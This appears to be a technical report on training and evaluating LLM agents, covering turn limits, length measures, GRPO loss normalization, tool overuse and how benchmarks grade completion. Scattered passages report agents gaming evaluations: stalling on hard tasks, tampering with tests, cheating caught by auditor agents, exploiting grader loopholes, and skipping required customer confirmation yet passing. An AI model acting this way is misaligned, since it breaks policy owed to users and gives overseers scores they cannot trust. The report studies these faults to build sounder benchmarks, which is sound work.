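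This evidence is weaker than it looks. Text sampled from one model is, on average, more probable under that model than under any other, and the difference adds up over a long attempt. Comparing attempts of similar length, as Zhu and colleagues also did, doesn't remove this effect. The whole-attempt calculation also includes the model's reasoning, while the per-step calculation covers only actions.

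### Varying the limit during training

If the agent's early steps are poor because of the fixed limit, training with varied limits should improve them. Zhu and colleagues tried this with a method called BudgetMix. For each group of attempts at a task, BudgetMix randomly picks a limit of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the maximum. The prompt includes the limit and the number of turns remaining. As in ordinary training, an attempt that runs out of turns without succeeding receives zero reward.

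On DeepCoder-MT, with a quarter of the full turn limit, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% after training with BudgetMix and GRPO, 31.5% after ordinary GRPO, and 42.8% before training. At the full limit, it scored 66.8% with BudgetMix and 66.5% with ordinary GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other training algorithms, PPO and GiGPO. GiGPO gives separate credit to individual steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. Averaged over the three algorithms, four environments and two model sizes, BudgetMix improved on ordinary training by these amounts:

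| Share of maximum turns | Average gain from BudgetMix |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 5.3 points |
| 75% | 4.0 points |
| 100% | 1.3 points |

The gain at the full limit is small but appears in 22 of the 24 comparisons. BudgetMix achieved it even though its training attempts had only about 55% as many turns available on average. Step quality also stayed stable or rose slightly during training instead of falling. These results suggest that training at one fixed limit caused much of the weakness under tight limits, and that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce it.

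Giving credit to individual steps helped less reliably. In FrozenLake, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% with GiGPO and 38.5% with PPO at a quarter of the turns, up from 30.3% before training. On DeepCoder-MT, the same methods lowered its score from 34.0% to 28.8% and 29.5%, respectively. GiGPO needs attempts that return to the same state, which is common on a small grid but rare when an agent writes programs.

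BudgetMix probably isn't the best way to train for a stated limit. Its reward follows the same rule as Trunc, which performed well below the leading rewards in Lamb and colleagues' comparison. Zhu and colleagues compared varied limits with a fixed one, so their gains don't show that zero is the best reward for an attempt that runs out of turns.

### Where extra turns stop helping

Song and colleagues tested their coding agent, SWE-Master, on SWE-bench Verified with limits from 25 to 150 turns. They compared the version trained by reinforcement learning with the one they had only fine-tuned on demonstrations. Both improved greatly as the limit rose, but began to level off after about 125 turns. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored higher at every limit.

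Its lead didn't reverse even at 25 turns, a sixth of the limit used in training. Unlike in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the comparison model had already learned from long demonstrations and may also have been slow. Song and colleagues also gave half credit for correct work when a run was forced to end, and scored one attempt per task instead of the best of eight. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment tests them separately.

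The plateau may come from the limit on the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, rather than from the agent running out of useful things to do. Song and colleagues kept the window at 128,000 tokens while they raised the turn limit. Their agent processed about 5.5 million input tokens over an average of 111 turns, or roughly 50,000 per turn. If the conversation grew steadily, it would have reached around 100,000 tokens by the end of an average attempt. Some longer attempts therefore probably came close to filling the window, which would end them whatever the turn limit.

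When raising the turn limit stops improving success, counting the attempts that reached the limit helps explain why. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks that involve text and images, allowed agents 5, 10 or 15 tool calls. Success rose when the limit increased from 5 to 10 calls, then hardly changed at 15. The share of attempts that failed by reaching the limit fell sharply from 5 to 10 calls and only slightly from 10 to 15. Most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as agents failing to connect separate pieces of evidence.

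Rankings can also stay the same over a wide range of limits. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), doubling the limit on 1,502 web shopping tasks from 15 to 30 steps had little effect on the order of the models. GPT-OSS-20B improved modestly but remained well below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-32B hardly changed. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' results, where the order stayed the same from half the maximum limit upwards and the reversals came when they cut the limit to a quarter.

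The share of forced endings is also a quick way to check how much the limit matters. If 3% of attempts reach the limit, raising it can add at most 3 points to the score, provided the agent doesn't behave differently with more turns. If 30% reach it, the ranking could be quite different with a longer limit.

### How benchmarks count forced endings

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives its rules for interrupted attempts on its page about DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks from the company Datacurve. (Together AI has a coding agent of the same name.) Each agent attempts every task four times. A timeout or a full context window counts as a failure, while errors by the model's provider or the test infrastructure don't count at all.

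An agent that times out on Terminal-Bench can still get credit for the work it has done. In one record on Harbor Hub, a site that stores test runs, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 ran out of time after about 35 minutes on a task to extract moves from a video, but still received the full reward of 1. In another record, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 made five attempts at a task. Three timed out, but the average reward was 0.60, so at least one of the timed-out attempts must have passed. Under Epoch AI's rule for DeepSWE, all three would have counted as failures.

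Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. It finishes 80 of them, 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Another 12 run out of time, and 5 of those have left correct work behind. The remaining 8 end because a server fails. The rules then give very different scores:

| Attempts that run out of time | Server failures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Failure | 60/100 = 60.0% |
| Grade the work left behind | Failure | 65/100 = 65.0% |
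| Failure | Left out | 60/92 = 65.2% |
| Grade the work left behind | Left out | 65/92 = 70.7% |
| Left out | Left out | 60/80 = 75.0% |

Epoch AI's rules match the third row. The rule in the last row is hard to defend, because an agent could raise its score by stalling on difficult tasks. Grading the work left behind and counting timeouts as failures are both reasonable, but scores from the two methods shouldn't be compared with each other.

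The result also depends on how a benchmark collects the agent's work. In version 1.1 of DeepSWE, Datacurve extracts only changes the agent has committed, meaning saved to the project's version history. Even if the benchmark gave credit for work left at a timeout, a correct fix that the agent hadn't committed would get no credit.

When a limit ends a run, it isn't always clear whether the agent or the infrastructure was responsible. *DeepSWE v1.1* stopped reporting how long agents take because the figure depends heavily on the host machine and the provider's load. A time limit has the same weakness, since a slow provider can make an agent run out of time and be recorded as failing. A turn limit avoids this problem. Faulty environments can also cause timeouts. Terminal-Bench's developers rejected a task from another benchmark, GAIA2, because its simulated events never occurred and every attempt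 timed out whatever the agent did.

Leaving out failed runs can also distort a score, but the possible effect is easy to calculate. The DeepSWE results for Claude Fable 5 omit 73 of 2,260 attempts because a US government directive suspended access to the model partway through testing. That is 3.2% of the total, so including them could have moved the overall pass rate by at most 3.2 points. But the total covers five sets of 452 attempts, and if the missing attempts all came from one set, they would make up 16% of it.

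Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page makes a similar calculation for 16 tasks that its test leaves out. Omitting them could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but the likely effect is much smaller because agents had already solved 11 of them in earlier runs.

Changing the time limit changes the test. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench removed the top entry from its leaderboard because the agent's developer, OpenBlock Labs, had set the limit to 30 minutes for every task. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this gave the agent more time on 75 tasks and less on 3, and most tasks normally allowed only five minutes. OpenBlock Labs resubmitted its results with the correct limits, and its agent returned to first place. The second run was needed to show that the extra time hadn't decided the ranking.

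Computing resources such as processor power and memory can have a similar effect. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* found a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. Terminal-Bench now requires new runs whenever its developers change the resources available to agents.

With version 4.0, its developers also set an eight-hour limit for every task, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and outputs that exceed a token limit. Even these errors can depend on the setup. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, sometimes exceeded its output limit, but the developers hadn't turned on a setting that allows longer outputs.

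A generous limit keeps timeouts from affecting the ranking, but the ranking then doesn't show how much work each agent needed. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its Terminal-Bench run, and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The eight-hour limit suits a developer who wants to know whether an agent can finish a task at all. A user who needs an answer within ten minutes would have to retest the agents with that limit.

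## What do response length and turn counts reveal?

An agent that takes more turns after training may have learned to check its work, or it may be repeating a call that keeps failing. Most training logs include some measure of length, and a sudden change in it is a good reason to read the attempts. But length alone seldom shows whether an agent is improving, partly because developers use the same name for different quantities.

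### Four measures of length

"Response length" can mean any of the following:

- Tokens per turn: what the model generates in one turn, including its reasoning and its tool call.
- Turns per attempt.
- Generated tokens per attempt: the sum of the model's output over all turns.
- Total context: the generated tokens plus the instruction, the tool output and any messages from a user.

Suppose a coding agent's attempts take 10 turns of 800 tokens each at the start of training and 25 turns of 280 tokens each at the end. The instruction is 1,000 tokens long, and the tools return 500 tokens per turn.

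| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per turn | 800 | 280 | −65% |
| Turns per attempt | 10 | 25 | +150% |
| Generated tokens per attempt | 8,000 | 7,000 | −12.5% |
| Total context | 14,000 | 20,500 | +46% |

A chart of "response length" for this agent could show a steep fall, a slight fall or a large rise.

Together AI's coding agent came to take more steps and write less in each. Together AI credits this change to excluding cut-off attempts, but it reports lengths only for a run that excluded them, so the same change might have happened without the exclusion. It also doesn't specify whether the response length it charts covers a step or a whole attempt.

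The agent may also have been thinking as much as before about each kind of step. Together AI found that it often used about 2,000 tokens to work out the cause of a bug and how to fix it, but only 100 to 200 to search or move through a file. An attempt with two hard steps of 2,000 tokens each and three easy ones of 150 would average 890 tokens per step. Adding 15 easy steps would lower the average to 335, even though the agent still used 2,000 tokens on each hard step.

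Total context can grow even when the number of turns doesn't. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with a simulated customer, replacing some of the customer's sentences with a marker for inaudible speech. When they tested the agents on τ²-bench with nothing hidden, the customer produced 28.7 sentences per conversation with an agent trained this way, compared with 19.1 with an agent trained on complete replies, and the conversations took no more turns.

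### GRPO and long failures

The usual form of GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over the group:

(1/G) × Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) × Σₜ (term for token t of attempt i)

Here G is the number of attempts and Lᵢ is the length of attempt i. At the start of an update, the term for each token is the attempt's advantage Aᵢ, so each token has a weight of Aᵢ / (G × Lᵢ). A longer attempt spreads the same advantage over more tokens.

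In the example of eight attempts at moving a meeting, each failure has an advantage of −0.775. If we leave out the division by G, which is the same for every attempt, each token has a weight of −0.000775 in a 1,000-token failure and about −0.000194 in a 4,000-token failure. The update therefore discourages each token of the short failure four times as strongly. Dividing by length also favors short successes, because it spreads their advantage of +1.29 over fewer tokens.

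Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, normalizes the loss by a fixed constant instead of each attempt's own length. Together AI uses the maximum context length as the constant. Song and colleagues also use a constant, so that their agent doesn't learn to favor short correct attempts and long incorrect ones.

Bao and colleagues instead add up the terms for all tokens in a group and divide by the total number of tokens. This is the same as dividing each attempt's sum by the group's average length. The table compares the three methods, assuming the two attempts that hit the turn limit are 4,000 tokens long and the other six are 1,000, which makes the average 1,750.

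| Divisor | Short failure, per 1,000 tokens | Long failure, per 1,000 tokens | Short failure, total | Long failure, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt's own length (GRPO) | −0.775 | −0.194 | −0.775 | −0.775 |
| Constant, here 4,000 (Dr. GRPO) | −0.194 | −0.194 | −0.194 | −0.775 |
| Group's average length, 1,750 | −0.443 | −0.443 | −0.443 | −1.77 |

The relative sizes within each row matter more than the absolute sizes, since changing the learning rate can offset a larger or smaller constant. Both alternatives give every token of a failed attempt the same weight, regardless of the attempt's length, so longer attempts have more total influence.

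Averaging over all tokens and using a fixed constant weight tokens differently when attempt lengths vary from group to group. If one of the long attempts ran to 40,000 tokens, the group's average would rise to 6,250. Averaging over all tokens would then cut the weight of every token in the other seven attempts, including the successful ones, by 72%. A fixed constant would leave those weights unchanged.

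Developers also need to check whether the length their code divides by includes tool output. If it does, one long search result reduces the weight of everything the model wrote in that attempt.

How much GRPO's length bias favors longer output depends on how length relates to success. If length is unrelated to success, attempts of any given length have an average advantage of zero, and dividing by length leaves it at zero. The bias matters more when long attempts fail more often. Training should then discourage long attempts, but dividing by length weakens this signal most for the longest ones.

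Other influences can outweigh the bias. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models in simple environments with objectives that divide by attempt length. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the model's reasoning shrank from 307 to 90 tokens over 200 training steps. Song and colleagues divided by a fixed constant instead, and their agent came to use more turns per attempt.

### Collapse and runaway growth

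An extreme change in response length can reveal a failure by itself. Plesner and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with LFM2 24B as the grader. The trained model's average response length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. A one-token response can't answer these questions, which fits the model's low final score.

They don't establish why this happened, but it may be because their scoring rule subtracts points for faults. A nearly empty answer would earn about 0, more than a full answer would earn if the grader mistakenly found enough faults in it.

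A run can fail even when response lengths look normal. With Qwen3 8B as the grader, responses grew slowly or hardly at all, but the 8-billion-parameter model's score on hard medical questions fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

On the legal and financial questions, responses got longer during training regardless of which grader was used. They averaged about 1,900 tokens (legal) and 2,400 tokens (financial) before training, and about 4,900 at the end. By then, the 5,000-token cap was cutting off between 35% and 96% of responses. A length curve that levels off near a cap may therefore look stable only because responses can't get any longer.

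Longer answers may have covered more of the grader's criteria, and some of the extra text may have been useful. Single answers like these can still earn partial credit when truncated, but an agent cut off before its next tool call may leave the task undone.

To find out whether extra length helps, developers can train a model to write less and compare the results. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, did this for math problems without tools. Their method multiplies the reward r by a factor that shrinks with length:

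R = r / (1 + α × L / average length of the group)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. After 800 training steps, ordinary GRPO scored 41.0% on the AIME24 competition problems with an average of 12,885 tokens. The new method scored 44.0% with 8,760. On the easier MATH500 set, it scored 88.7% with 2,405 tokens, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 for GRPO. Much of the extra text was therefore unnecessary.

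Shortening responses further reduced accuracy. A model trained with a 4,000-token limit used 3,419 tokens on AIME24 but scored only 32.5%. Another method cut MATH500 answers to 1,265 tokens, and accuracy fell to 60.5%.

The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose a penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward r for every 1,000 tokens. A wrong answer with r = 0 then receives −0.4 if it is 4,000 tokens long, but almost 0 if it is one token long. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO will favor the shortest. In Li and colleagues' experiments, subtractive penalties quickly shortened responses and worsened task performance at every strength they tried. Under their multiplicative rule, a wrong answer with r = 0 receives zero reward at any length, so the model has no incentive to fail briefly.

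### Unnecessary and repeated tool calls

Tool calls can increase for a similar reason. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to solve math problems with Python and rewarded only correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 tool calls per problem to 6.8. This reward doesn't penalize tool calls, so an extra call raises the expected reward even if it makes a correct answer only slightly more likely.

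To test this, they continued training with a new reward. A correct answer earned 1 minus 0.05 per call, and a wrong answer earned −1. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of answering correctly without a call, so its average reward is 0. If one call raises the chance to 52%, the average reward becomes 0.52 × 0.95 − 0.48 = 0.014, so the call is worthwhile. If the call raises the chance only to 51%, the average reward is −0.0055, and the agent does better without it.

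Across three math benchmarks, the change cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of tool calls from 5.1 to 1.7, while average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32-billion-parameter model made about 60% fewer calls with slightly higher accuracy. Most of the extra calls were therefore unnecessary for these problems. Some may have been useful, since the smaller model's accuracy on AIME24 fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, although that set has only 30 problems.

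The work on negative credit showed that training with a reward based only on the answer can discourage tool calls when failed attempts contain more of them than successful ones.

The number of calls also doesn't show whether an agent is making progress. Bao and colleagues trained an agent with ordinary GRPO on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions, with about 40% of the customer's sentences hidden. About 70% of the training conversations contained an exactly repeated tool call.

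| | With a repeated call | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the 16-turn limit | 77–84% | 27–41% |
| Score | 35–38 | 53–61 |

Bao and colleagues suggest that the agent repeats a call because nothing in its context records that the call failed. Repetition uses up turns, so it could cause many of the failures. But the comparison exaggerates this effect if long conversations contain more repeats just because they contain more calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being a repeat, 23% of conversations with five calls would contain a repeat, as would 56% of those with 16.

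The STAGPO training method provides some evidence that agents can repeat calls and still finish. The agent writes down what the task requires and what information is missing, and training compares turns from different attempts that have reached the same situation. In its developers' tests with the same starting model, the success rate was 76.8% with STAGPO and 62.5% with GRPO. The STAGPO agent reached the turn limit less often but didn't repeat calls less often, so repetition alone doesn't explain why conversations run out of turns.

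Some repeated calls are sensible. A coding agent should run the same test command again after changing the code, and an agent waiting for a file to download may need to check twice. A repeat is more suspicious when nothing relevant has changed since the previous call and the result is the same. Developers should compare the number of repeats per call, not just the share of attempts that contain one, and check what happened between the two calls.

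### Repetitive reasoning and its warning signs

An agent can also repeat itself without making identical calls. Wang and colleagues found that their models' reasoning was varied at first but later settled into fixed phrases. They call this an "Echo Trap", in which training reinforces a pattern that once earned reward until the model uses it almost everywhere.

Three measures served as warning signs. The standard deviation of reward shows how much outcomes vary across attempts at the same task. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and a sudden rise or erratic movement often accompanied a breakdown in reasoning. The gradient norm measures the size of the change to the model that a batch of attempts calls for, and spikes often marked a collapse from which the model was unlikely to recover.

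| Environment, trained with PPO | Reward spread | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Fell sharply at step 40 | Collapsed at step 90 |
| Bandit (choosing between two options) | Reached its low around step 70 | Peaked at step 120 |
| Sokoban | Collapsed near step 10 | Collapsed near step 10 |

The reward spread gave a useful warning in FrozenLake but none in Sokoban. The gradient spike in FrozenLake gave no early warning because it came at step 90, at the same time as the drop in reward.

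The reward spread can also fall because the agent is improving. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It falls from 0.5 to 0.22 whether success rises from 50% to 95% or drops from 50% to 5%. In FrozenLake, the spread dropped while the agent was performing near its best. Developers need to check the spread alongside the average reward and look for changes in the agent's reasoning.

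Entropy has a different weakness. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), later work by much of the same team, describes reasoning that varies between attempts but has little to do with the task. For example, an agent might say in many different ways that it will look carefully and then act, without mentioning where the boxes are, and its entropy would stay high because the wording varies.

The 2026 paper separates these two kinds of variation with an identity from information theory:

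H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z | X) is its variety for a given input, and I(X; Z) is the mutual information, or how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

The team estimates mutual information without a separate grader. For each piece of reasoning, the program calculates the probability the model assigns to it after each input in the batch. It then checks how often the input that produced the reasoning gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs, reasoning that fits all of them equally well would match its own input 1.56% of the time.

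In training runs, the measure fell well before task success did, while entropy remained high. Across runs with different settings, one version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. It is a better warning sign than entropy, but its correlation with success is modest.

Reasoning length is a weaker guide to this problem. It declined in all eight of the paper's comparisons, which the team interprets as a sign that reasoning was becoming more formulaic. But one of the eight was a Sokoban run with a filter that kept mainly tasks with varied rewards. Reasoning got shorter in that run even though the filter improved both mutual information and success.

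Short reasoning can still be useful. In the 2025 experiments, reasoning in the Bandit task shrank from 66 tokens to 18, but the model trained with reasoning scored 100%, compared with 81% for one trained without it. In Sokoban, where reasoning remained much longer, the two scored almost the same, at 21.5% and 20.7%. The 2025 paper suggests that rewards for final success don't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. A direct way to find out whether reasoning helps is to train and test the agent without it.

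### Do attempts fail because they are long?

Song and colleagues collected attempts by two strong models on four sets of programming tasks. In all four, the share of attempts that solved the problem fell as the number of turns rose. Most of the successes took between 20 and 60 turns. They attribute the decline to harder tasks taking longer and to errors and irrelevant text accumulating in long conversations.

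Yet when they trained their own agent by reinforcement learning, turns and reward rose together. The two findings are compatible if difficult tasks both take longer and fail more often. In this constructed example, longer attempts succeed more often on easy tasks and on hard tasks, but less often overall:

| Tasks | Short attempts that succeed | Long attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
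| Hard | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| All | 66 of 100 (66%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

A developer who looked only at the last row might try to shorten attempts and make the agent worse on both kinds of task.

The way a harness scores attempts that reach the limit can also create part of the relationship between length and failure. If it counts them all as failures, the longest attempts fail by definition, even though some may have left correct work behind, as Song and colleagues found. Grading that work shows how much of the relationship comes from the scoring rule.

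Developers can separate these explanations by recording the task, outcome, type of ending and all four length measures for every attempt. They can then compare successes and failures at the same task and average the differences over tasks. This removes the effect of task difficulty, but it leaves out tasks the agent always or never solves.

If there are too few attempts per task, developers can group tasks by difficulty. Song and colleagues estimated difficulty from the success rate over 3 to 12 attempts. The attempts used to estimate difficulty should be separate from the ones being compared. Zeng and colleagues call a question simple if a model answers it correctly without tools in at least half of eight tries. They appear to use the same eight tries as the baseline for measuring the effect of tools. If so, the baseline is too high because some questions will have passed the threshold by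 luck, and this exaggerates the harm that tools seem to do on simple questions.

Attempts that the harness cuts off need to be analyzed separately because their length shows only where they were stopped. Suppose attempts either finish in 4 turns or run to a limit of 16. If the share that reaches the limit falls from 50% to 25%, the average drops from 10 turns to 7, even though the attempts that finish are no shorter. Reporting the share of attempts cut off and the median length of the rest would make this clear.

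Comparisons between checkpoints have a similar problem. Suppose an agent first solves 40 easy tasks in 5 turns each, and later also solves 20 hard tasks in 14 turns each. The average length of its successes rises from 5 turns to 8, even though it still solves the easy tasks in 5. Comparing only tasks that both checkpoints solve would avoid mistaking this rise for slower work. Success on harder tasks could explain some of the growth in Song and colleagues' attempts, although they suggest that their agent also learned to explore and check its work more thoroughly.

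Even a comparison within one task doesn't prove that length caused the result. An agent that makes an early mistake often takes more turns and is more likely to fail, and cutting the attempt short wouldn't repair the mistake. To measure the effect of extra turns, developers have to vary the turn limit and rerun the agent.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per turn fall while turns rise | Less thinking, or more easy steps | Compare length separately for searching, editing and testing |
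| Output shrinks to almost nothing | A reward for brevity, grader errors or broken formatting | Read the outputs and calculate the reward for an empty one |
| Output grows toward the cap | Useful detail, a grader that favors long answers, or weak penalties for long failures | Track truncation, then retrain with a length penalty that applies only to successes |
| Tool calls rise but success doesn't | Calls that cost nothing, or harder tasks | Use fixed tasks, then retrain with a small cost per call |
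| The agent repeats identical calls | A stuck agent, or sensible rechecking | See whether anything changed between the calls |
| Reward spread within groups falls | Mastered tasks, or repeated failure | Check average reward and whether the reasoning matches its input |
| Longer attempts fail more often | Harder tasks, early mistakes or the scoring of forced endings | Compare within tasks, grade unfinished work and vary the turn limit |

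## How does a test decide that a task is complete?

Every comparison of agents, turn limits or training methods relies on a grader to decide which attempts succeeded. A grader might compare a database with a target, run software tests, inspect files, search the agent's reply for an answer, or rely on the judgment of a person or another model. Each grading method misses different mistakes, and the missed mistakes affect the score.

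### Comparing a database with its target

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe a retail task in which a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The attempt passes if it meets two conditions:

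- The final database is identical to the one that results from returning the bottle and refunding her credit card.
- The agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

The agent can look up orders in any order and word its replies in any way. This is fair to agents that take different routes, but the test doesn't check the route itself. The shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, yet an agent that processes the return without asking leaves the same database as one that asks first, so it passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may therefore not be enough to show success.

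The method also assumes that each task has exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguity. Princeton HAL now offers a version without the 24 faulty airline tasks. The answer keys for some of those tasks required cancellations that the airline's policy doesn't allow, so an agent that followed the policy would fail.

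The current version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, came out in March 2026 and adds banking tasks. To handle a disputed transaction, for example, an agent may have to freeze a card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Sierra measures success by whether the agent made the correct updates to the database, so the test can catch steps done in the wrong order only if the order affects what the database records.

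Checking the tool calls as well can catch some of these mistakes. For the telecom tasks in the previous version, τ²-bench, Inspect Evals (a collection of ready-made tests) reports that an attempt passes only if the agent makes all the required calls and the final state matches the expected one. Like training rewards that compare calls with a reference, this check may fail an agent that completes the task in another valid way.

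*SABER* (2025) found that on τ-bench, mistakes in actions that change the database decisively predicted failure. Each additional deviation in the number of such actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks. But part of this result follows from how the benchmark grades. Lookups can't change the database, so an agent that needlessly opened another customer's records would lose no points.

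### Running software tests

In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a bug report and the code as it was before developers fixed the bug. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set failed on the old code and should now pass. The second set already passed and should still pass, which checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

Tests written for one particular fix can reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task involving pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code. The bug report is a request for pyreverse to show the types of variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the report, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error.

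Terminal-Bench applies the same idea to a wider range of work, including database snapshots, mathematical proofs and music scores. Since version 3.0, it has copied the agent's finished files into a separate container for grading. This makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests and lets the developers regrade saved work after correcting a test.

One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected output for Spark SQL, a different system. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine of those tasks relied on outside software or websites that had changed, and eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid approach. Most of the agents compared scored higher after the fixes. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%.

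Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed another 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. A change to the first digit of the version number now means that users need to run the agents again. A change to the second means that only the graders changed, so users can regrade the saved work instead.

### Inspecting files and settings

OSWorld tests agents that operate ordinary desktop programs, and its graders check the documents, settings or web pages that the agent leaves behind. Epoch AI notes that an agent gets full credit even if it reaches the right state by an unintended route.

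The hard part is listing every acceptable state. One task asks the agent to set the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. If an empty line separates them, a person might select both paragraphs together, which changes the empty line too, or format them one at a time, which doesn't. Both results are correct. Another task asks the agent to join two tables without saying what to do with the second header row.

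XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes these cases. The benchmark's developers had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release, but users later reported about 300 problems, which took around ten people two months to fix. When a task had several valid results, the team usually kept the instruction and changed the grader to accept more of them. It also made some graders allow small differences in color or formatting, and replaced some checks of a web page's structure with checks of its URL.

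Such repairs make scores from different dates hard to compare. Epoch AI reports that the team has changed the instructions of another 10% of tasks since that release.

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its graders use many weighted checkpoints per task. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, while the benchmark's own leaderboard also gives partial scores.

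An agent's average partial score can be much higher than its full completion rate. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each of 20 equally weighted checkpoints, its average partial score is 95%, but it completes the whole task only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. A partial score can show progress while an agent still completes few tasks, but the full completion rate is more useful to someone who needs the whole job done.

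### Matching answers and scoring by rubric

The second condition in the water bottle task is an example of answer matching. The grader searches for the two amounts but ignores the words around them. An agent that wrote "you won't save 54.04 or 41.64" would meet the condition, and so would an agent that listed every price in the shop. An agent that rounded the amounts to whole dollars would fail. Requiring the whole reply to match stops agents from listing answers, but also rejects correct replies with an extra word or different phrasing.

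A rubric can cover qualities that are hard to express as a program. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, used one for coding tasks in its *Research Update* (2025). One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji. The project's developers had written 26 tests for it, including one that checks that taking the second symbol from a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand returns the pizza.

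Those tests can't measure whether the documentation is adequate or the code is readable. METR's staff therefore also checked each submission by hand for missing functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other problems with code quality, and counted it as complete only if it had none of them. Manual review covers more of what a developer wants, but it takes skilled labor and depends on the reviewer's judgment.

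A language model can apply a rubric more cheaply, but it makes its own mistakes. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs and compared programmed checks with a model judge. The programmed checks matched human judgments more closely, especially when success depended on small details of a program's state. Wei and colleagues designed those checks for their own tasks, so the result may not hold for a benchmark whose checks are less carefully designed.

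Judges that read the whole attempt can notice things that a check of the final state can't. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that try to improve scientific prediction models. One separate agent measures the improvement on hidden data, and another reads the attempt for misconduct. Zhong and colleagues tested these auditors on attempts from an earlier pilot that were known to involve cheating, and auditors from three model families flagged every one. People also agreed with the auditors on a sample of clean attempts. Both tests are necessary because an auditor that flagged everything would pass the first.

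### Two conditions for a valid test

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist:

- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: the grader records a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task.

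A coding task fails the first condition if the agent remembers the published fix from its training data, even if the tests are perfect. It also fails this condition if nobody can complete it. It fails the second condition if the grader accepts an incorrect fix or rejects a correct one.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how their results were reported. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation. The table lists some of the faults and their reported effects, including a fault in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that the team examined separately.

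| Benchmark | Fault | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An agent that does nothing passes tasks with impossible requests | 38% of tasks passed |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Score about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores extra text, and a model judge accepts some empty replies | Score 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
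| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a "SLEEP" command in the log without checking that it ran | Score 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites have changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | Score 28 points too low |

The OSWorld figure looks like an upper limit. Thirteen of 46 is 28%, so an agent's score could drop by that much only if the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task.

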